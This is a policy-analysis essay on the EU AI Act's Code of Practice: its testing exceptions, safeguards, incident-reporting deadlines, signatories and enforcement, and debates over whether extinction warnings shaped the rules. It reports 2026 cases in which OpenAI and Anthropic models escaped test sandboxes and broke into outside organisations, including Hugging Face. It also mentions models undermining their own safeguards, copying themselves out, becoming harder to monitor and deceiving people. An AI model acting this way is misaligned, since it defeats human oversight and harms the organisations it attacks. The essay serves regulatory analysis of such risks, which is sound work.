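The other exception is for a model that is at least as safe as an existing "safe reference model". The new model must not score meaningfully higher on the relevant tests, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. But a model already on the market when the Code came out can serve as the reference without going through the Code's procedure, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company could avoid outside testing by comparing a new model with an old one that no outsider had examined. The exception would not help the company in the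 example if its new model is more capable than its earlier ones.

Outside testing continues after release. The company must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, that same version with the fewest safeguards, and any available written reasoning from both. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

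### Protections, reports and the next round

The company in the example treats its model as having reached the tier, so it adds protections. It might use another AI model to monitor every action, require a person's approval before the model connects to a new server, and at first sell the model only to vetted customers. The Code also mentions defences against a model that tries to undermine its own safeguards. The company then tests whether the protections work under attack and repeats the assessment. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must not go ahead. If the model is already on sale, the company may have to restrict or withdraw it.

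The Code's security rules define "insider threats" to include AI models as well as employees, and they require isolated test environments, called sandboxes, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself to an outside system. At a minimum, security measures must also protect against outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

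The report to the AI Office has to explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are and what would make its reasoning fail. It includes the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. For its most capable models, the company normally sends an updated report at least every six months. The company also reviews its framework at least once a year.

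### Closer to precaution than to expected value

The Code uses both probability and severity, but it does not require a company to multiply them into an expected value or to compare the result with the model's benefits. A company must define its risk tiers by capability, so a model that can escape oversight may need strong protections even if its developer thinks it very unlikely to try. This suits loss of control, because tests can provide some evidence of what a model can do, while any estimate of the overall probability is little more than a guess.

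The Code has no specific rule for a risk whose probability and severity nobody can estimate. The drafters dropped their earlier suggestion that a provider might have to show that such a risk was extremely unlikely. The precautionary principle remains in a recital, which gives guidance on identifying risks but not on deciding whether they are acceptable.

Two binding requirements still constrain a provider that does not know how risky its model is. Its safety margin must reflect its uncertainty, and it may proceed only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. Read literally, this means a company may not release a model if it cannot reach a conclusion about the risk. In practice, a company that wants to release a model can usually conclude that the risk is acceptable, since it writes the criteria and may express its estimates in words rather than numbers.

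The procedure is therefore closer to precaution, because a provider that has signed the Code is supposed to act even when the risk is uncertain. But nobody outside the company decides how much risk society should accept. The burden of proof shifts when the Commission wants to intervene. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

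### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Code sets a deadline for a first report, which runs from the moment a provider learns that its model was involved in an incident:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
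| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A provider must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model contributed, and reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The provider describes the harm, the events that led to it and its own response, then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It must submit a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of the resolution.

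A near miss can be a reason for a provider to review its framework and update its report on the model, though the provider does not have to report each near miss separately. An incident at another company can also be a reason for such a review or update if it involved a similar model. This matters for catastrophic risks because a provider can learn from a small failure elsewhere before a large one happens.

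The cybersecurity category goes beyond the wording of the Act. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. It does not list cyberattacks as such. The Act's definitions prevail over the Code's, so a provider could argue that it need not report a break-in that did little damage.

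### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies that accepted the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others were small firms with no model in the upper tier, so the safety chapter had no practical effect on them. The chairs and vice-chairs had written that chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

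Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, especially through departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals or requirements that exposed trade secrets. These objections are commercial and do not concern whether advanced models could be dangerous.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He had a point about testing, since the Act does not require outside evaluators. But the Code is voluntary, and Meta could meet the Act's duties in another way. Meta also had a practical reason for caution that Kaplan did not mention. It had released many of its models for download and could not withdraw them if it later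 found a risk unacceptable.

xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were very harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright rules an overreach. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, and his company now accepted the part of the Code closest to the letter's concerns while rejecting the rest.

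Signing the Code had a practical advantage. In its published answers about the Code, the European Commission promised that for the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. In its guidelines of July 2025, it warned that companies that had not signed might receive more requests for information and access, because the Commission would know less about how they complied.

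### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies with models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In 2026, legislators postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but kept the timetable for general-purpose models.

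In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) sets out the new powers by article. The Commission can

- demand documents and information (Article 91);
- evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92);
- order a provider to comply, reduce a risk or take a model off the market (Article 93);
- impose fines (Article 101).

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act or for failing to answer a request properly, but not for breaking the Code alone.

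According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute publishes, technical talks with companies had been the AI Office's main tool since 2025 and would continue, and the Office planned to use its formal powers only when talks were not enough. This approach gives companies a reason to be open but also makes the Office dependent on what they choose to disclose.

The Office also had few people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. A year earlier, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs had called for 100 staff in the Office's safety unit, and for faster hiring and higher pay to attract technical experts. Even if all 38 joined the existing 36, the total of 74 would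 be well short of 100.

The Commission did more on another of the chairs' requests, a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. The AI Office opened one in 2026, along with a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. These channels matter because most of the evidence in the procedure comes from the companies under review.

### The first requests for information

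The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information", which he considers misleading. The Office expected companies to have already checked whether their models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

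The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that week that this was the first use of the new powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that she did not name the companies. In October she listed security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", which all correspond to parts of the Safety and Security chapter. The first round therefore went beyond catastrophic risk, but a good part of the questions came from the procedure the drafters had built around such risks.

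### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had argued in 2025 against making providers assess all four named risks. Stan called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems.

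The incident involved two of the four named risks, cyber offence and loss of control. OpenAI had not told its models to attack Hugging Face, so for a time it had failed to direct them reliably, which is the first part of the Code's definition of loss of control. The incident is much weaker evidence for the last part, an inability to shut a model down. According to Captain Compliance's *EU AI Act Enforcement Powers Activate*, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, called the incident a warning shot and said that companies could no longer rely on luck.

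As a signatory, OpenAI had committed to assess such risks both during development and after release, to allow for its safeguards failing, and to use sandboxes. The escape does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke these commitments, since signatories do not promise that their sandboxes will work. Afterwards, OpenAI had to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its models were involved, and to reconsider whether its framework was still adequate. Other signatories with similar models had reason to reconsider theirs.

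Accounts differ on how the EU found out about the intrusion. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a corporate blog post". He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) states that OpenAI also disclosed the events to the AI Office. Both could be right if OpenAI published its account first and notified the Office later. Whether it met the five-day deadline depends on when it notified the Office.

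Benifei's criticism is strong whichever came first. The Code relies on a company to notice an incident, decide that it is serious and report it. In July, the Office could not yet compel OpenAI to hand over documents or give access to its models. It has since gained those powers, but it still needs to know about an incident before it can ask about it.

In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a second incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

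### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Anthropic announced on 31 July that its models had also broken into three outside organisations during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. Virkkunen disclosed this at a summit in Dublin in October. "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", she said. Some outlets called this an investigation, but the only formal step they described was a request for information.

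The cases raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagreed, according to Constantin’s *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Article 3(63) excludes models still in research or development, but Article 55 covers risks from a model's development.

One way to reconcile the two provisions is to look at whether the model later goes on sale. If it does, its provider has to deal with the risks that arose during development. If it never does, the Act may not apply, even though the model could do just as much damage. Herbosch and Bastians think that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Signatories have promised to manage risks throughout development, but the Commission cannot fine a company for breaking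 that promise unless it has also broken the Act.

### Pressure for stronger enforcement

By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and staffing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Virkkunen was arguing for international rules, citing that summer's cases of AI agents that had escaped their environments and deceived people. The EU had also backed a proposal led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety.

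In November, three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the EU's national leaders, with support from two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The organisations wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check the computing power and test results that companies report, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. The Code's procedure also depends on those test results. If a provider's tests are poor, its tiers, margins and estimates will be wrong too, and the AI Office needs its own experts to notice.

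The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information the same month. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor. Under the Code, a signatory should already be telling the AI Office about such changes. The drafters' examples include a model whose written reasoning has become less legible to humans.

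## Competing explanations of the outcome

Researchers and commentators disagree about why the EU's rules cover weapons and loss of control. Some credit the warnings of 2023, others point to start-ups or the wider technology industry, and some deny that the warnings had any effect. Few set out to measure that effect, and most studied related questions, such as what campaigners asked for or why the rules became weaker.

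### What campaigners and newspapers argued about

In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner asked how civil-society groups tried to influence the Act and why they campaigned on different issues. Fenner systematically analysed policy and campaign documents and found two camps in Brussels. Traditional digital-rights groups treated fundamental rights as the most pressing issue, while newer groups focused on AI wanted to reduce existential risks. Fenner attributed the split to the groups' institutional setting, organisation and funding.

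Campaign documents show what a group asked for in public, but not whether legislators listened. They can also hide a group's motives, as the early papers of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did by arguing from liability and present harms. The two camps also wanted some of the same rules, so either could claim the duties on foundation models as a success.

*Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) used automated language analysis and qualitative reading to study how EU policy documents and media articles discussed the risks of general-purpose AI around the time of ChatGPT's rise and the introduction of the AI Act. The main emphases it reports are cybersecurity, the uneven distribution of computing power between regions, education and AI literacy, and the effects of risks that occur at scale. The last resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, but extinction is not on the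 list. This counts against the idea that fear of extinction dominated the EU debate. It is weaker evidence about the law itself, because a few drafters can add a sentence to a recital even if most documents discuss other things.

National debates may have differed. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which hand-coded Swedish opinion pieces, found that long-term risk was "not very present" in them, unlike among AI developers and computer scientists in the United States. The sample was fairly small and covered one country. In *The Politicization of the EU's AI Act*, Crum compares how much attention four newspapers (Süddeutsche Zeitung, Le Figaro, the Dutch NRC and The Irish Times) gave the Act and which concerns and actors they featured. Crum also examines whether the size of a country's AI industry or its existing digital regulators explain the differences.

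Crum also examines whether newspapers presented the Act as a contest between Europe and outside rivals or as a choice among the interests of EU citizens. If the French and German newspapers wrote mostly about outside rivals, that would fit the industrial explanation of why those governments objected in November 2023. Coverage of extinction would be harder to interpret, because the negotiators met behind closed doors and had their own advisers.

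If the warnings did shape the law, they probably did so through experts, officials and diplomats rather than public pressure. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not connect the danger with their own lives. Concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. One of the researchers works at the Centre for Future Generations, which had warned about loss of control in 2023, so this is partly a criticism of their own side.

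### Did European start-ups cause the retreat?

In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang (2025) asks why the EU first pursued strict rules for general-purpose AI and then weakened them. Wang compared four texts from June 2022 to December 2023 and used process tracing, which reconstructs a single case step by step to identify causes. The sources include drafts, companies' position papers, records of lobbying meetings and press reports.

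American companies lobbied hard in the first half of 2023 with little success. Wang counts 67 recorded meetings in March, the most in any month. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven with members of the European Parliament, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. The Parliament still adopted a stricter text in June. Mistral and Aleph Alpha then began lobbying their own governments, and by December the negotiators had given up much of that text.

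Wang tested three explanations for why two small firms succeeded where much larger ones had failed:

- Privileged access to their own governments fits the evidence well.
- A different message does not, because large and small companies alike argued that strict rules would damage European competitiveness, and both combined private meetings with public statements.
- Greater trust in the start-ups' technical information has only indirect support. Wang acknowledges that the sources cannot show how legislators judged credibility.

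Wang suggests that officials valued the start-ups more as symbols of European independence, because they supplied little technical detail. A Commission briefing for a 2023 meeting with Mistral supports this. It stated that 73% of foundation models came from the United States and 15% from China, and that dependence on foreign models put Europe's AI capabilities at risk.

Wang found few records of large American companies lobbying national governments, but such records are less complete than the Parliament's register of meetings, so finding few is weak evidence that the companies lacked access.

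None of the three explanations involves warnings of extinction, so the thesis cannot rule out those warnings as a cause. It also explains only why the rules became weaker. The start-ups opposed rules for models, yet the final law has binding ones. In the last days of negotiation, the compute threshold even fell, and adversarial testing became compulsory in the upper tier. Wang treats even the lower threshold as a concession because only GPT-4 exceeded it. This does not explain why legislators kept an upper tier and cited weapons and loss of control to explain it.

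### A Silicon Valley view of risk

Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, look for influence in the assumptions of EU texts. They ask which "sociotechnical imaginaries", meaning shared visions of a desirable future and of risks to avoid, lie behind the EU's approach. They compared the AI Act, the Code of Practice and the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019. They read each text closely and coded passages under eight headings, such as the future it promises, the risks it names and the actors it makes responsible.

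Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that the EU shares Silicon Valley's "technosolutionism", the habit of treating social conflicts as technical problems. The 2019 guidelines called for continuing ethical judgement and citizen involvement, whereas the Code relies on model reports, tests and audits. Oleart and Flores Moleón see companies as co-producers of the rules because companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk and supply most of the evidence.

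Their reading fits the Code drafters' preference for risks that a company can test for, which favoured weapons and loss of control over discrimination.

However, a shared outlook does not show who influenced whom. Product-safety law relied on risk assessment and documentation long before AI companies took an interest in it, and the Commission built its 2021 proposal on that law. Oleart and Flores Moleón also overstate what the texts leave out. They write that the Code does not address environmental impact, but providers must consider environmental risks when they list possible systemic risks. The Act's documentation duties also cover energy consumption, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out.

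### Were the regulators swayed?

Two assessments of the December agreement, published within four days of each other in January 2024, disagreed about the warnings of catastrophic risk. In one of them, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Cornelia Kutterer judged that debate about existential risk was probably one of several influences on the rules on systemic risk. Just before this, the paper complains that the agreement left the link between capabilities and risks unclear. Kutterer may therefore have been blaming the debate for that confusion as well as crediting it with the new category.

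As background, Kutterer described both an increasingly vocal community of extreme-risk researchers and the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Negotiators could have drawn on Anthropic's policy, which was published in September 2023 and tied safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, but OpenAI published its framework ten days after the deal. This background shows at most that such ideas were circulating.

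The second assessment, *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), was published by the Brussels think tank CEPS. It said that EU regulators had "not been swayed by the alarmism" around the drafting, and it welcomed the Act's omission of the extinction risk that Ursula von der Leyen had raised in September.

As CEPS correctly said, the Act does not mention extinction. But the legislators adopted much of the reasoning used to argue that AI could cause it. The draft of 6 December 2023 already covered weapons, self-replication and problems of control, which are common steps in such arguments.

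Ćemalović (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) as an Existential Threat*, also finds little about extinction in the law, but considers this a gap. The article argues that EU legislation has no applicable framework dedicated to existential threats from AI, and calls the Act the smallest common denominator of what governments wanted. No part of the Act is dedicated to such threats, but its duties on systemic risk apply to some of them, and the Code requires signatories to assess loss of control.

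### Does precaution depend on people in the far future?

CEPS attributed the warnings to longtermism, which it described as the view that improving the long-term future should be the absolute priority today. Officials who compare policies usually discount future effects, so a euro next year counts for slightly less than a euro now. According to CEPS, longtermists set the discount rate at zero. People who might live in the far future then count as much as people alive today and outnumber them, so preventing extinction takes priority over every other goal.

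With a discount rate r, a harm that occurs in t years has a present value of

harm ÷ (1 + r)^t

Suppose a disaster kills 1 million people and officials discount at 3% a year:

| Time until the disaster | Deaths as counted today |
|---|---|
| 5 years | about 863,000 |
| 50 years | about 228,000 |
| 500 years | 0.4 |

Discounting makes little difference to a disaster five years away, though it almost erases one five centuries away. The EU's rules apply to models that companies are selling now. If such a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the disaster within five years, the discounted expected loss would still be about 863 deaths, without counting anyone in the far future.

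Future generations matter to the calculation only when the probability is extremely small, so a legislator who thinks the chance is closer to 1 in 1,000 does not need to count them.

Under EU law, a precautionary case requires a grave possible harm and enough scientific evidence to show that the risk is more than hypothetical. It does not require a zero discount rate or an appeal to people in the far future. CEPS also wrote that discounting reflects the chance that a future effect never occurs. But analysts can include that chance in the probability they assign to the effect, and if they also raise the discount rate because of it, they count it twice.

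CEPS made a better point when it argued that AI might help people monitor diseases, cut carbon emissions and make medical discoveries, so stopping its development could itself cause deaths. This is a serious objection to a pause, but a weaker one to requiring tests before a model is released, because testing delays the benefits only briefly unless it finds a danger.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (AlgorithmWatch, 2025), Loi, Müller and Spielkamp raise objections that also apply to near-term dangers. They argue that estimates of AI risk are experts' personal judgements about unprecedented events, not observed frequencies. They also deny that a large enough benefit can outweigh a violation of basic rights. These are good reasons to distrust expected-value calculations, but the Code does not require companies to multiply probability by severity.

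Loi and colleagues also describe a slower path to catastrophe. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy might fail to cooperate against a later threat. Kutterer cites a similar argument by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen that existing problems such as disinformation can raise existential risk even without very advanced AI. On this view, fear of catastrophe was a reason to keep discrimination and disinformation on the Code's compulsory list.

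### Did talk of extinction serve the industry?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, gives AlgorithmWatch's fullest version of the claim that extinction warnings were a diversion. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies answer such evidence by talking about future disasters, which makes present harms look small and the companies look like the only ones able to control their products.

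Kayser-Bril's evidence is that executives who signed the pause letter did not pause, that earlier official documents on AI risk did not mention societal collapse, and that von der Leyen praised voluntary rules moments after quoting the extinction statement. Kayser-Bril does not claim to know that the companies coordinated, and thinks it more likely that they noticed the power of the story and used it.

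The extinction statement is a better example than the pause letter, whose prominent signatories included no heads of the leading laboratories. Von der Leyen's speech is ambiguous because she also urged legislators to adopt the AI Act quickly.

If companies wanted to distract officials with talk of extinction, we would expect them to have raised it when they lobbied in Brussels. Wang reports that OpenAI instead told the Commission, in a white paper of 2 May 2023, that general-purpose AI was low-risk overall and that the company could monitor high-risk uses itself. On 24 May, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he withdrew two days later. By 30 May he had signed the extinction statement.

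Google (2023) made a similar argument when it opposed the tiers in October. Both companies thus drew officials' attention to particular uses and away from dangers in the model itself. Their lobbying is better evidence of inconsistency than of diversion.

A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. According to Wang, Microsoft wanted stricter duties only for the most capable models, which it proposed to identify by compute. Concern about extreme dangers is a respectable reason to exempt most models from those duties, and large companies can afford them more easily than small rivals. But the duties would still have applied to OpenAI, Microsoft's partner. The clearest case of one kind of risk displacing another came in March 2025, when the Code's drafters made discrimination a risk that companies could choose whether to consider. The drafters have not said whether any company asked for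 that change.

Extinction warnings might also have distracted the public from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI, and then rated their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

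Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate should not be "either-or". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reproduces a summary in which Hoes called the distant danger "sci-fi doom", so sympathy for the warnings is unlikely to explain the result.

The experiments are good evidence against diversion among ordinary readers, at least in the short term, but they do not settle whether it occurred among legislators. A negotiator can worry about two risks at once but cannot spend the same hour on both biological weapons and biased recruitment. Testing for diversion among negotiators would require agendas and records of how they used their time.

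### Effective altruism and enforcement

Some critics suspect that effective altruism influences which risks the EU polices. MLex's *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, published as core parts of the Act neared enforcement, described the movement as one of the groups competing to set priorities.

Loi and colleagues argue that the movement's ideas, staff and money have spread generally into politics and philanthropy. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in the movement, directed to AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's fellowship also placed a policy adviser with a US senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. These examples concern research funding and US politics, and do not show who set priorities in Brussels.

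Some evidence comes from closer to the EU. FLI's lobbyists explained their motives on an effective altruism forum, and researchers known for work on extreme risks helped write the Code. Fenner found that funding helps explain which issues campaign groups choose. However, Oleart and Flores Moleón note that the technology sector spends more on lobbying in Brussels than any other sector, so anyone claiming that money influenced the outcome has to consider both sides' spending.

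The AI Office's first actions do not require this explanation. Its first requests also covered copyright, and its later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed break-ins that would concern a regulator with no interest in the far future. The suspicion would be stronger if the Office later pursued loss of control and neglected equally serious complaints about discrimination, though even then officials might only be following the Code.

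### How to tell influence from coincidence

Evidence helps decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Under Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of those two likelihoods.

The word "corrigibility" in the Parliament's Article 28b may indicate that somebody who knew AI safety research helped with the drafting. Suppose, using invented figures, that the word had a 40% chance of appearing with such help and a 4% chance without it. The ratio is 10, so an observer who began with even odds should now think such help about 91% likely. This would only show that a drafter knew the research, not that a public letter had changed anybody's mind.

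Other evidence is much weaker. The pause letter came before the Parliament's vote, but the vote would probably have taken place anyway, so its timing has a ratio close to 1. The passage on weapons in recital 110 would be likely if safety campaigners had asked for it, but also if drafters had simply copied the G7 code. More decisive evidence would come from records that the negotiators and drafters made at the time:

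| Open question | Would point to catastrophic-risk arguments | Would point to another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the rapporteurs propose duties for foundation models? | Notes from early 2023 that give loss of control as a reason | Notes that mention only ChatGPT and the burden on small firms |
| Why did the threshold fall to 10^25? | Advice about dangerous capabilities below 10^26 | A wish to include GPT-4 whatever its dangers |
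| Why did recital 110 include weapons and control? | A request that cites safety researchers | An instruction to reuse agreed international wording |
| Why did discrimination become optional in the Code? | Messages that rank catastrophic risks above it | Legal advice on the words "specific to" |

Drafts with tracked changes would help most if they showed who proposed each change. Interviews are useful too, but participants have reasons to give inaccurate accounts. Campaigners may claim credit to impress their funders, and politicians may prefer to say nobody influenced them.

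Even if researchers found that drafters copied the G7 code, they would still need to know who added references to weapons and self-replication to the earlier White House commitments that the code resembled, and whether those people would have done so without the public warnings.
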